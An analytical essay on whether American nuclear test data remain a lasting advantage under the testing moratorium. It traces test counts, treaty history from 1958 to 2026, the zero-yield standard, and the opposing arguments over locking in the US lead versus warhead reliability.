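# Nuclear test data as a lasting American advantage under the testing moratorium

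## Nuclear tests, the moratorium and the claim about test data

A nuclear test is an experiment in which a nuclear device explodes. Eight states conducted more than 2,000 of them between July 1945 and September 2017. The United States accounts for about half, and it stopped testing in September 1992. Each test produced measurements, along with records of what the designers built, what they predicted and what happened. American weapons laboratories still use these test data. Since the 1990s they have maintained the country's warheads through simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection, in a programme called stockpile stewardship.

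Many analysts regard American nuclear test data as a lasting advantage. According to their lock-in argument, a ban on testing preserves the lead of the state that had learned the most when testing stopped, which was the United States. Some Americans think the ban harms their country more than it helps. Critics in China and India saw the same American lead and objected to it.

### What tests were for

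The U.S. Department of Energy's official list of American tests, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives four reasons for a test: to prove that a weapon works as designed, to advance weapon design, to determine a weapon's effects and to verify its safety. The list leaves out the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because they were not experiments. In *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail*, a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory study, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2021) class about 75 per cent of American tests as weapons related, 8 per cent as safety tests and 7 per cent as effects tests. The remaining 10 per cent covers joint tests with Britain, checks on weapons already in service, peaceful explosions and work on detecting other countries' tests.

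Weapon development took the largest share because warheads became much more complicated than the first bombs. In a basic fission weapon, conventional explosives compress plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction runs through the metal. Boosting adds a little deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. They fuse and release extra neutrons, which split more of the metal. In a two-stage, or thermonuclear, warhead, a fission device called the primary releases the energy that compresses and ignites a separate component called the secondary.

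American designers wanted more energy from each pound of nuclear material, and warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. According to Frankel and colleagues, a new design typically needed around ten tests before it entered service. Some of those tests might fizzle, and other designs were tested but never entered the stockpile. After testing moved underground, crews usually lowered the device down a deep vertical shaft in a canister packed with instruments. The explosion created a cavity that collapsed within minutes, often leaving a crater at the surface.

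Effects tests measured what a nuclear explosion does to other things. In 1946 the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll, one above the water and one below it, to see what blast and shock did to ships. A high-altitude series in 1962 first demonstrated the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electrical systems far from the explosion. Later effects tests mostly examined whether missiles, satellites and re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) would survive x-rays. For these tests the military dug tunnels into a mountainside. A long conical pipe carried the x-rays to a chamber holding the equipment, and a mechanism pinched the pipe shut before debris could follow.

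Safety tests checked that an accident, such as a fire that set off a warhead's conventional explosives, would not cause a nuclear explosion. Stockpile tests checked that weapons in service still worked. The official list has no separate category for stockpile tests, so it does not show how many there were. Under Project Plowshare, the United States tried using nuclear explosives for excavation and civil engineering. It also ran tests to calibrate detection equipment and to find out how well another state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity.

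The number of nuclear tests doesn't measure how much their sponsors learned about warhead design, because some tests mainly served other purposes. For example, a test that exposed a satellite to x-rays produced a good deal of information, mostly about satellites.

### How many tests, and why the lists differ

The counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025), which relies on tests that governments or intergovernmental organisations have announced or reported.

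| State | Atmospheric | Underground | Total | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 (1,054 with joint British tests) | July 1945 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 |
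| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 |
| All | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 | | |

The two American totals, 1,030 and 1,054, differ because only the second includes the 24 tests that the United States ran jointly with Britain. The lower count comes from an earlier edition of the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994). Later editions include the joint tests, so adding their total of 1,054 to a British total of 45 counts those tests twice. The independent researchers Norris and Cochran (1994) counted 1,051 in *United States Nuclear Tests*, a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council.

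A second difficulty is that one test can involve several devices. Frankel and colleagues count 1,149 American detonations in 1,054 tests, one of which used six separate explosions. The Arms Control Association likewise counts India's three simultaneous explosions on 11 May 1998 as one test, its two on 13 May as another, and Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions on 28 May as one. This way of counting follows the definition of a test in a 1974 treaty.

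The table also omits what may well have been a nuclear test in 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash over the ocean south of Africa that looked like an atmospheric nuclear explosion. Independent experts think Israel probably carried out the test with South African cooperation, but no government has officially said so.

Despite these discrepancies, the United States conducted the most tests by any method of counting, followed by the Soviet Union, and China conducted far fewer than either.

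### How testing stopped

Governments restricted testing in stages. In 1962 and 1963 the Kennedy administration sought a complete ban with the Soviet Union, but the two sides could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Both countries continued testing underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. The United States doubted that it could verify a lower limit.

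The halt to testing began in Kazakhstan, where a protest movement pressed Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet government announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991. American campaigners and legislators responded with a moratorium bill, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed on 3 October 1992, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* recounts. The last American test, Divider, had taken place ten days earlier. A joint test with Britain was almost ready but never took place.

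The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes that law's central provision, which forbids American underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tests after that date. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, so the moratorium has since depended on successive presidents choosing to keep it.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in Geneva in January 1994. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account from an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, records that China and France strained the talks by announcing further tests, which they said they needed to have enough data to stop. According to the Arms Control Association's yearly counts, China tested seven times and France six between the start of 1993 and the middle of 1996. Both governments evidently believed that test data collected before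 a ban would still be useful afterward.

India blocked agreement in Geneva, where treaties needed consensus, so Australia took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The United States signed two weeks later, on the first day it could. On 13 October 1999, after a short debate about whether stewardship and monitoring would work, the Senate rejected ratification by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

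The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing the treaty's verification system, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications overall in July 2026. More than 90 per cent of the system's 337 monitoring facilities are running, but inspectors cannot demand access to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

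Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether signatories have a legal duty not to test in the meantime. The Arms Control Association argues that they all do, and points out that the five permanent members of the Security Council said in 2016 that a test would defeat the treaty's purpose. Frankel and colleagues write that the United States may or may not have such an obligation. It is safer to say that each nuclear power observes a declared halt, which it could end without breaking any test-ban treaty in force if it tested underground and, for the United States and Russia, below 150 kilotons.

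That possibility became more immediate on 30 October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon indicated that no explosions were planned. Eleven months later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted that none had taken place. The United States has accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site, and Russia of very low-yield testing. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that both governments deny testing. The available seismic data on the alleged Chinese explosion are inconclusive.

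### Zero yield and subcritical experiments

The accusations concern very small explosions, so they depend on the line between a permitted experiment and a banned test. The CTBT forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The negotiators left out a definition because a technical list of forbidden activities might have created loopholes.

The usual dividing line comes from the physics of the chain reaction. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. If each fission causes on average less than one further fission, the reaction dies away and the material is subcritical. If each causes on average more than one, the reaction grows and the material is supercritical. A nuclear detonation needs a supercritical reaction.

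The United States interprets the treaty as a "zero yield" standard, which bans every test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical reaction, however little energy it releases. The name is slightly misleading because, as Frankel and colleagues point out, an experiment can meet the standard and still release some nuclear energy, as long as the reaction does not sustain itself.

The zero-yield standard permits subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives to shock or compress nuclear material but arrange the experiment so that the chain reaction dies out. The United States conducted 34 of them between the start of its moratorium and May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The standard forbids hydronuclear tests, which go a little further and produce a supercritical reaction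 with a very small energy release.

Sources disagree on whether Russia and China accept the same line. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies finding that Russia and China may regard some hydronuclear experiments as lawful, and Frankel and colleagues describe the Russian definition as allowing tests of very low yield. A Russian deputy foreign minister co-wrote in 2017 that the treaty bans explosions whatever their yield, but a government could still hold that a sufficiently small release of energy is not an explosion.

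### The claim in six premises

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued in November 2025 that renewed American testing would help Russia and China most. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes his argument, both countries are at a disadvantage because the United States has run far more tests and has much better computational tools, and a restart would let them catch up. *Experts* (Losey, 2025), an article in the trade publication Defense News, reports that experts took the same view. IPPNW lists a closely related objection to the treaty from 1996, that it froze each nuclear power at the level of development it had reached.

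The claim contains six separate premises:

1. Nuclear tests gave knowledge that nothing else gives.
2. The United States gained more of this knowledge than any other state.
3. The knowledge keeps its value as warheads age and the people who ran the tests leave.
4. Simulation adds to that value, because old test data can be used to correct and check new computer models.
5. Rivals cannot obtain equivalent knowledge while testing is halted, whether by secret tests, laboratory work or other means.
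6. The resulting lead in warhead design matters militarily.

Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another, so each has to be judged separately. For example, the United States could have the best test data in the world and still gain little from a ban if China had already learned from its 45 tests all it needed for the weapons it wants.

The test counts are mainly evidence of whether the United States learned the most from testing, and they are only a rough guide to that. About 790 of the 1,054 American tests, or three quarters, were weapons related, which is probably more than all Soviet tests combined. But the United States conducted less than one and a half times as many tests as the Soviet Union overall, and more than twenty times as many as China. If the number of tests is what matters, the claim of an American advantage is much stronger for China than for Russia.

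## The case that a test ban preserves an American lead

By 1958, more than thirty years before the United States stopped testing, American officials were arguing that a test ban would lock in their lead over the Soviet Union. Analysts have revived the argument since October 2025, mostly about China and with much the same reasoning. A country that is behind usually learns more from its next test than a country that is ahead. If both test, the gap narrows, and if neither tests, it stays roughly the same. The leading country can therefore benefit from a ban even though its own weapons improve more slowly.

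### Eisenhower's advisers in 1958

In January 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered studies of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if testing stopped. A working group of the National Security Council, chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, reported in March. Its members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the warhead programme. The group expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of the year. Weight mattered because a lighter warhead of the same yield (the energy it releases) can go on a smaller missile, or travel farther on the same one.

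If testing continued indefinitely, however, the group expected the lead to disappear. A warhead of any given weight has a practical limit on its yield. The United States was already close to that limit for heavy warheads, though not for light ones. Both countries would approach it in time, and the Soviet Union would probably improve faster because it was further behind.

The group did not recommend a ban. Its members could not agree on whether one would help or harm the United States militarily, and they saw reasons for doubt. Soviet missiles could carry heavier warheads, so the United States had more need of the light ones that further tests would improve. The members expected the weapons groups to deteriorate rapidly if laboratory staff came to believe that testing had ended for good. They also expected Soviet designers to narrow the gap over time even without tests, partly through espionage.

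Eisenhower's scientific advisers drew a firmer conclusion from the same report, which they discussed at an air base in Puerto Rico in April. According to the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959), they judged that a halt would leave the United States technically superior "for at least several years" and that the country could not keep that position in any other way. They wanted an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack, a large series of American tests planned for 1958. The timing was part of their case, since a country that expects a ban to preserve its lead has good reason to finish its most useful tests first.

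That summer Keeny, in *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*, sent Eisenhower's staff a paper from the White House science office that made the argument more fully. The paper accepted that more tests would strengthen American weapons in absolute terms, but argued that they "will not increase our relative strength, and may even decrease it". According to the paper, an earlier halt would have left the United States with a much greater advantage than it had in 1958. The United States had tested warheads for a very wide range of uses, and they were probably better than Soviet warheads in every category. The science office had no evidence that the Soviet Union had comparable small battlefield weapons. The paper did not estimate how long the American lead would last.

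The same writers thought the main problems in missile defence lay in electronics, and that better guidance would improve ballistic missiles more than higher yields would. If they were right, the United States could safely stop testing, but a Soviet disadvantage in warheads would also matter less.

According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Summary of Print Volume III*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission thought a halt to testing would damage national security. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles favoured a halt, mainly because he feared world opinion would turn against a country that went on testing. In August the administration settled on a three-year suspension, which would lapse unless the two sides made progress on inspection. The argument that a ban would lock in an American lead supported this proposal but was probably not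 the deciding reason for it.

Testing resumed before the advisers' forecast of "at least several years" could be fully checked. Both countries stopped testing late in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

### McNamara and the treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground testing, so it could not freeze warhead design. Robert McNamara, President John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, nevertheless told senators that it would protect the American lead, in testimony that the journalist I. F. Stone quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1970. McNamara reasoned that underground tests were harder and more expensive, and that the United States had substantially more experience with them. He argued that limiting the Soviet Union to such tests would slow its progress and "prolong the duration of our technological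 superiority". He added that a properly inspected ban on all tests would do this even better.

According to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*, McNamara claimed that American weapons of small and intermediate size gave more yield for their weight than Soviet ones. He also counted more than 500 American missiles, due to rise to over 1,700 by 1966, and a fraction of that number of Soviet ones. The Soviet Union was ahead only in very large weapons. He spoke of prolonging American superiority but did not say for how many years. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later went further. He wrote, in a passage that Stone also quotes, that even a limited treaty required Moscow to accept "permanent American superiority", and that Kennedy therefore did not count on Soviet agreement.

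Senator Stuart Symington gave the technical reason in written answers to a colleague, printed in the Congressional Record (1963) on the day the Senate approved the treaty. He wrote that progress tends to be harder for the country breaking new ground, because yield for a given weight has a theoretical limit. Unlimited testing would let the Soviet Union advance relatively quickly in the classes where it was behind.

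The Joint Chiefs of Staff came to agree with McNamara that unlimited testing on both sides was allowing the Soviet Union to narrow the gap, according to a memoir by Phil Goulding, a Pentagon press officer, which Stone cites. In return for their support, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better monitoring of Soviet activity. The administration thus planned to keep its lead partly by testing more. The 1963 treaty is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that a complete halt preserves a lead, although McNamara evidently believed that too.

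If a test ban protects the leading country's advantage, it is not obvious why other countries would join. The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement* reports that Senator Frank Church raised this problem at Harvard in March 1963. He favoured a ban because the United States was ahead, and he thought the Russians were holding out for the same reason. Yet Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the limited treaty that July. Stone attributes this to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, the cost of the arms race and Khrushchev's quarrel with China. A government may well accept a lasting disadvantage in warhead design to get something it wants more. It may also consider the disadvantage smaller or less important than its rival does.

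### The Senate vote of 1999

President Bill Clinton's administration asked the Senate to approve a complete test ban in 1999, seven years after the last American test. Clinton had already chosen to conduct none of the 15 further tests that the 1992 moratorium law authorised (Rombach, 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, German Institute for International and Security Affairs).

By then the lead consisted of a completed test record, the largest of any country. In 1958 the advisers had hoped for several years of superiority under an agreement that might soon lapse. But the CTBT has no end date, so any advantage it protected would have to last indefinitely without new tests.

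According to Rombach, the objections that prevailed in the Senate included concerns about the safety and reliability of American warheads and the difficulty of verifying that China and Russia had stopped testing. A senator could hold both objections and still agree that the United States had learned more from testing than any other country. Stockpile stewardship had only just begun, and the American lead would be worth little if scientists could not maintain the country's own weapons without tests or if rivals went on testing in secret.

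Some supporters of the treaty think time has answered these doubts. George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, said in 2013 that senators might have been right to vote against the treaty in 1999, but that stewardship and better monitoring had since made it right to vote for it. *Don't Resume Nuclear Testing*, a 2020 commentary by a former American diplomat for Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, cites Shultz's view and adds that the moratorium and the treaty would seem to "lock in" an American advantage.

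### The argument since October 2025

Since President Donald Trump's October 2025 announcement on nuclear testing, supporters of this argument have used it to oppose resuming tests. The supporters, who do not entirely agree with one another, claim that American designers know more than their rivals, that the rivals would learn more from further tests than the United States would, and that an American test would free other countries to test.

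James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It* (2025) that American weapon scientists "almost certainly" understand the physics better than their Russian and Chinese counterparts. He relies mainly on the number of tests, which makes the inference reasonable for China but on its own shows much less about Russia.

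The Stanford commentary offers some evidence about how much each country learned per test. In 1988 its writer visited the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk with an American team, and their hosts showed them a vertical shaft, about three feet across, for a coming test. A team member from the Nevada site said American shafts were typically nine to eleven feet across. That is roughly nine to thirteen times the cross-section, which leaves far more room above the device for instruments that must capture data in the instant before the explosion vaporises them.

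If the two shafts were typical, American scientists could take more measurements in each test, and the number of tests understates their lead over Russia. But the comparison rests on one shaft, seen on one visit, and a colleague's remark. Space for instruments also does not show how good the instruments were or how well the results were used. Rombach says China's tests relied on inferior instruments.

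Supporters differ most over which countries would gain from further tests. Gregory Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025) that Chinese designers could learn much more from another test than American or Russian designers, who have so much data that they may not learn much. Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, expects both China and Russia to gain, as do Acton and Rombach, though Acton thinks China would gain more. The case is stronger for China because it does not depend on whether Russian designers still have much to learn.

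In an earlier article for The National Interest, *Why China's Alleged Nuclear Testing Makes Case for Ratifying the Test Ban* (2020), Kulacki wrote that Chinese designers learned barely enough from their tests to fit one warhead on each of their new mobile and submarine-launched missiles. More tests, he argued, could help them make lighter warheads, which would be easier to fit several to a missile, and build more warheads from a limited supply of plutonium. Rombach adds that China could also use tests to develop small battlefield weapons, with yields below a kiloton, which it might want for a conflict over Taiwan.

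Kulacki also concedes that both China and the United States may now be able to develop reliable new warheads without explosive tests. If so, China's small test record constrains it less than the lock-in argument requires, and a ban preserves a difference in experience but not much of a difference in weapons.

These writers can all accept that the United States would learn something from testing. Goodman and Mallin, both former government officials, cite Jill Hruby, a former head of the agency responsible for American warheads, in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* (2026). She says that very low-yield tests would provide additional information but that stockpile stewardship does not need it. Goodman and Mallin conclude that of all nuclear-armed countries the United States has "the least to gain and the most to lose". Like the White House paper of 1958, they compare what the United States would gain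 with what other countries would gain.

Suppose a round of tests would teach American designers an amount *a* and a rival's designers an amount *b*. If the choice is between both countries testing and neither testing, then testing changes the American lead by *a* − *b*. A ban protects the lead whenever *b* is larger than *a*, even if *a* is substantial. Nobody can measure these amounts, and knowledge of warheads does not lie on a single scale, but the two sides still have to argue about which country would learn more. To refute the lock-in argument, critics have to show that American scientists would learn at least as much as the rival's, not just that they would learn something useful.

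The condition applies only if American restraint affects what rivals do, so much depends on the claim that an American test would free others to test. The evidence is strongest for Russia. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, it said it would not test unless the United States did first. After Trump's announcement, President Vladimir Putin promised "reciprocal measures", and Goodman and Mallin write that he reportedly asked his security council to draft options for new tests. China has announced no such condition. Kulacki hopes China would decide against testing even after an American test, so he does not regard a Chinese response as automatic.

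Acton expects China, Russia and North Korea to follow an American test, and thinks a Chinese test would almost inevitably lead India to test and then Pakistan. He also thinks some of these countries might test before the United States could. The preparation times that Rombach takes from a Clinton-era directive support that concern. The United States would need six to ten months for a basic test with minimal instruments and two to three years for a fully instrumented one, while tests to develop a new weapon could take up to five years. An administration in a hurry would therefore get the least data from its first test, while giving other countries a reason to begin their own test programmes.

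### If a rival tests anyway

The Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 showed how quickly a lead preserved by a moratorium can change. Bethe's group had judged in 1958 that, without further tests that year, the Soviet Union would not have a 20-megaton warhead. In the spring of 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told McNamara that the Soviet Union had tested a warhead of about 58 megatons and had exploded 34 large devices in its latest series. They attributed the argument that a ban would preserve an American lead to the ban's supporters, and replied that the Soviet Union now had a substantial lead in very high yields and knew more about the effects of high-altitude explosions.

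Some leads of this kind are not worth having. By that summer the Joint Chiefs were telling senators that they had never considered 100-megaton weapons important. According to McNamara, the United States could build a 50- to 60-megaton bomb without further tests, but smaller and more accurate weapons were more efficient. Still, the American decision not to test after 1958 had protected the American lead only while Moscow also refrained from testing.

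In the terms used above, a rival that will test whatever the United States does gains *b* either way. American restraint then gives up *a* without reducing that rival's gain. A president might still have good reasons not to test, such as cost or the risk of encouraging other countries to build nuclear weapons, but preserving the lead over that rival would no longer be one of them.

Very small secret tests, which the United States accuses Russia and China of conducting, fall between these cases. A rival might gain a small amount *s* from such tests now, and a larger amount *b* if an American test gave it an excuse to test openly at full scale. American restraint still protects the lead if *b* − *s* is larger than *a*.

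Acton cites a 2012 judgement by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, that very low-yield tests were unlikely to give Russia new strategic capabilities beyond its past experience. The Academies also found it unclear how China could use such tests to modernise its forces. Acton therefore thinks the two countries would benefit little from them. Rombach thinks the explosion China allegedly conducted in 2020 may have been large enough to help it check simulations and design new battlefield warheads. He too opposes American testing, but if he is right about that explosion, China is already gaining some of what the moratorium is supposed to deny it, and the moratorium does less to protect the American lead.

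Even open Chinese testing would not settle whether the United States should test, because Washington would also have to consider Russia. An American test in reply to China would meet the condition Russia set in 2023 for resuming its own tests, removing whatever restraint still held Russia back. Washington would have to decide whether what it learned was worth more than what Russian designers would gain.

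## The case that the ban weakens the United States

Opponents of the test ban mostly accept that the United States has more test data than any other country, but they doubt that a halt to testing protects this advantage. They argue that the United States weakens its position relative to Russia and China by obeying a strict rule while those countries keep learning from very small tests. They also argue that American warheads become less reliable as they age and that American designers lose experience. The complaint about reliability would matter even if no other country tested.

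Both complaints go back to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration had to decide how small an explosion a "comprehensive" ban should forbid.

### How the United States chose zero yield

The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories initially wanted the treaty to allow some small tests. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon arms control official, presented the evidence at a December 2025 symposium of the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank (Trachtenberg 2026, *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?*). He cited a history by Paul Brown of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which reports that the Defense Department favoured a limit of 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, recalled in 2012 that the laboratories had asked for a limit below one kiloton. They wanted to check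 whether the first stage of a warhead was working.

In August 1995, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, said that tests with yields of up to 500 tons would let designers watch the boost gas inside a primary ignite and begin to burn. A primary can't reach its full yield without this step, so a small test could show whether an old or altered one would start properly. Such tests would be useful, but this doesn't establish that the United States needed them.

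A low limit also had an advantage for enforcement. Under a zero-yield rule, only a country that cheats can run tests too small for monitors to detect. A limit close to the smallest detectable explosion would let compliant countries run those tests too. But it would also let every member test openly up to that size. If Chinese designers learn more from each test than American ones, as Kulacki and others argue, a 500-ton limit would have narrowed the American lead.

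Franklin Miller told the symposium that, as a senior Pentagon official, he had unsuccessfully proposed allowing extremely low-yield tests, known as "whisper boosting". Defense Secretary William Perry supported him, and the British and French leaders wrote to Clinton in favour. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opposed the idea. According to Miller, when the laboratory directors backed it, she threatened massive cuts to their budgets unless they supported zero yield. They gave in, and Perry then reluctantly changed his position.

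In Schneider's simpler account, Clinton rejected the technical advice he received, against the opposition of the Pentagon and all the laboratories. Schneider and Miller agree about what the laboratories first wanted. But if Miller is right, the directors officially supported zero yield by the time Clinton decided. In the passage Schneider quotes, Robinson confirms the request for small tests and doesn't mention a threat.

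Miller was recalling an argument he had lost thirty years earlier, and neither he nor Schneider gives O'Leary's side. Miller says Clinton established stockpile stewardship to make up for the loss of whisper boosting, but the Congressional Research Service dates the programme to 1993, two years before the zero-yield decision. Clinton may instead have promised it more support in 1995.

Sources also disagree about whether other governments accepted the American reading of zero yield. Miller says the United States sent Britain, France, Russia and China a note explaining its reading. Britain and France issued similar notes, but Russia and China did not reply, which he takes as a rejection. Their silence is weak evidence of rejection, though it isn't evidence of agreement either. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves 2020), by an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Los Alamos, cites 1999 Senate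 testimony by Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, that zero meant exactly zero and that the negotiating parties, including Russia, had understood this. Miller concludes that nobody can accuse Russia or China of violating the treaty by testing at very low yields, because the treaty does not define zero yield.

### The Senate debate of 1999

Robinson testified against the zero-yield rule on 7 October 1999, the same day as Ledogar and six days before the Senate voted. He warned that if the United States kept strictly to zero while others experimented up to the limit of detection, "we will be at an intolerable disadvantage". Schneider (2025) quotes the testimony in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*. Ledogar's evidence did not answer this point, because he described what governments had agreed to and Robinson was worried about what they could do undetected.

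Opponents could also cite recent Russian statements. In April 1999 Viktor Mikhaylov, a senior Russian atomic energy official, said that Russia would conduct hydronuclear experiments with practically no release of nuclear energy. He added that such experiments could help the established nuclear powers make their arsenals more reliable. Senator Richard Shelby raised these statements in the hearings. They support the claim that Russia meant to follow a looser rule than the American one, but they don't show how much Russian designers would learn from the experiments.

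Doubts about stewardship added to these objections. The Senate rejected the treaty 48 to 51, 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

The vote had less effect on American testing than the treaty's opponents might have hoped. Later presidents kept the moratorium and the zero-yield standard, so the United States still accepted the restriction that Robinson had called intolerable, despite refusing to ratify the treaty.

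### Whether a thousand tests are enough

Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official who worked on nuclear strike policy, spoke at the same symposium as Miller and Schneider. He listed five common arguments against renewed testing that he considers questionable or false. One is that data from the more than one thousand tests the United States has conducted should be enough to resolve future problems with its warheads.

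Scheber calls this partly true. He says the archive will help with some problems but not others, because the laboratories ran most American tests to explore new concepts or push existing designs further, not to collect the measurements needed to check computer models of existing warheads. The most advanced models came later, and testing stopped before the laboratories could design experiments to benchmark them.

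The timing partly supports Scheber, though the 15 further tests that Clinton declined to conduct could have filled some of these gaps. Scheber questions whether American data are good enough. They could fall short of that standard and still be better than any other country's, which is the lock-in argument's claim. If an essential measurement is missing, the United States still has a lead, but it is worth less than one would expect from the number of tests.

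Scheber also disputes the assertion that no warhead problem since 1992 has required a test. He describes a warhead, still in the stockpile, that failed in a nuclear test before the moratorium for reasons nobody has explained. Engineers changed its design and servicing procedures but could not run another test to confirm that the changes worked. A second warhead had a movable component that let the user choose between outputs. Engineers were worried about the component, so they made it immovable, which left the weapon less versatile. Scheber doesn't name either warhead, and he says he has not had access to reliability details for several years, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the problems still matter.

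Laboratory directors have said they would not take money from simulation and experiments to prepare for a test. Scheber replies that Congress could pay for the preparations separately. Others fear that a test would damage tall buildings in Las Vegas, but he thinks scientists could learn a lot about existing warheads at yields low enough to avoid this.

The last of the five assertions is that an American test would lead other countries to test. Scheber dismisses it because most studies of nuclear proliferation find that states act in their own interests rather than in response to what other countries do. But a government acting in its own interests might well decide to test once an American test had made testing less politically damaging. Russia has said openly that it will refrain from testing only as long as the United States does. Scheber's argument works better against the claim that every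 nuclear power would automatically follow.

### The danger of a dud

Schneider makes a stronger claim about reliability than Scheber. He expects that within a decade or two an undetected defect could disable a whole leg of the triad, the American combination of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. He argues that the expense of stewardship is reducing the number of warhead types, so a single flaw affects a larger share of the arsenal. As evidence that such flaws occur, he cites the defects that laboratories found in warheads after the 1958 to 1961 testing halt.

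He also says that the United States now has its least experienced warhead designers since the late 1940s. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who oversees the weapons laboratories, partly agrees. On 13 May 2026 he told senators that the country had "lost our mojo a bit" in designing new weapons (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026). But at the same hearing he said that the United States did not need explosive tests to assure the reliability of its weapons. The laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, had again certified them that year.

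The certifications are evidence against an immediate problem, and Schneider's warning is mostly about later decades. The certifications are less reassuring about changes that have made warheads differ from the versions that were tested. Scheber says engineers have made significant changes of this kind while extending warheads' lives, and he recalls a saying at the laboratories in the early 1990s that no change to a nuclear warhead is small. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said in 2000 that putting redesigned warheads into the stockpile without testing them was "nonsense".

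Schneider also quotes Robert Gates, then defence secretary, who said in 2008 that the United States could not keep a credible deterrent and reduce its stockpile without either testing or modernisation. Schneider says it has done neither. But Gates offered modernisation as an alternative to testing, and Wright told the senators that seven major warhead modernisation programmes were under way. If those programmes are what Gates meant by modernisation, his warning no longer gives much support to a return to testing. However, they could create pressure for new tests if they produce warheads too different from tested ones.

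### What rivals might gain

In 2019, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. He argued that testing above zero yield would help Russia improve its weapons, and that the United States had given up the same benefits by complying.

John Foster, a warhead designer and former director of Livermore, said in 2016 that hydronuclear tests of less than one ton could give a rival high confidence in how a weapon performs at low yield. Schneider adds that Russia's internal definition of a nuclear test apparently starts at one ton, so its scientists could conduct these experiments without counting them as tests. Foster's statement is most relevant to small battlefield weapons. It doesn't show that a test below one ton could prove that a large two-stage warhead works.

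After Trump's announcement in October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, said the Central Intelligence Agency had confirmed to him that both Russia and China had conducted supercritical tests. He said the tests were recent and part of the two countries' modernisation programmes. But Admiral Richard Correll, the incoming head of Strategic Command, had told Congress that month that neither country had conducted a nuclear explosive test. The two men may have been using different definitions of a nuclear test.

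If Cotton is right, American restraint can now discourage only larger tests, and the case for American testing depends heavily on how much designers learn from small tests.

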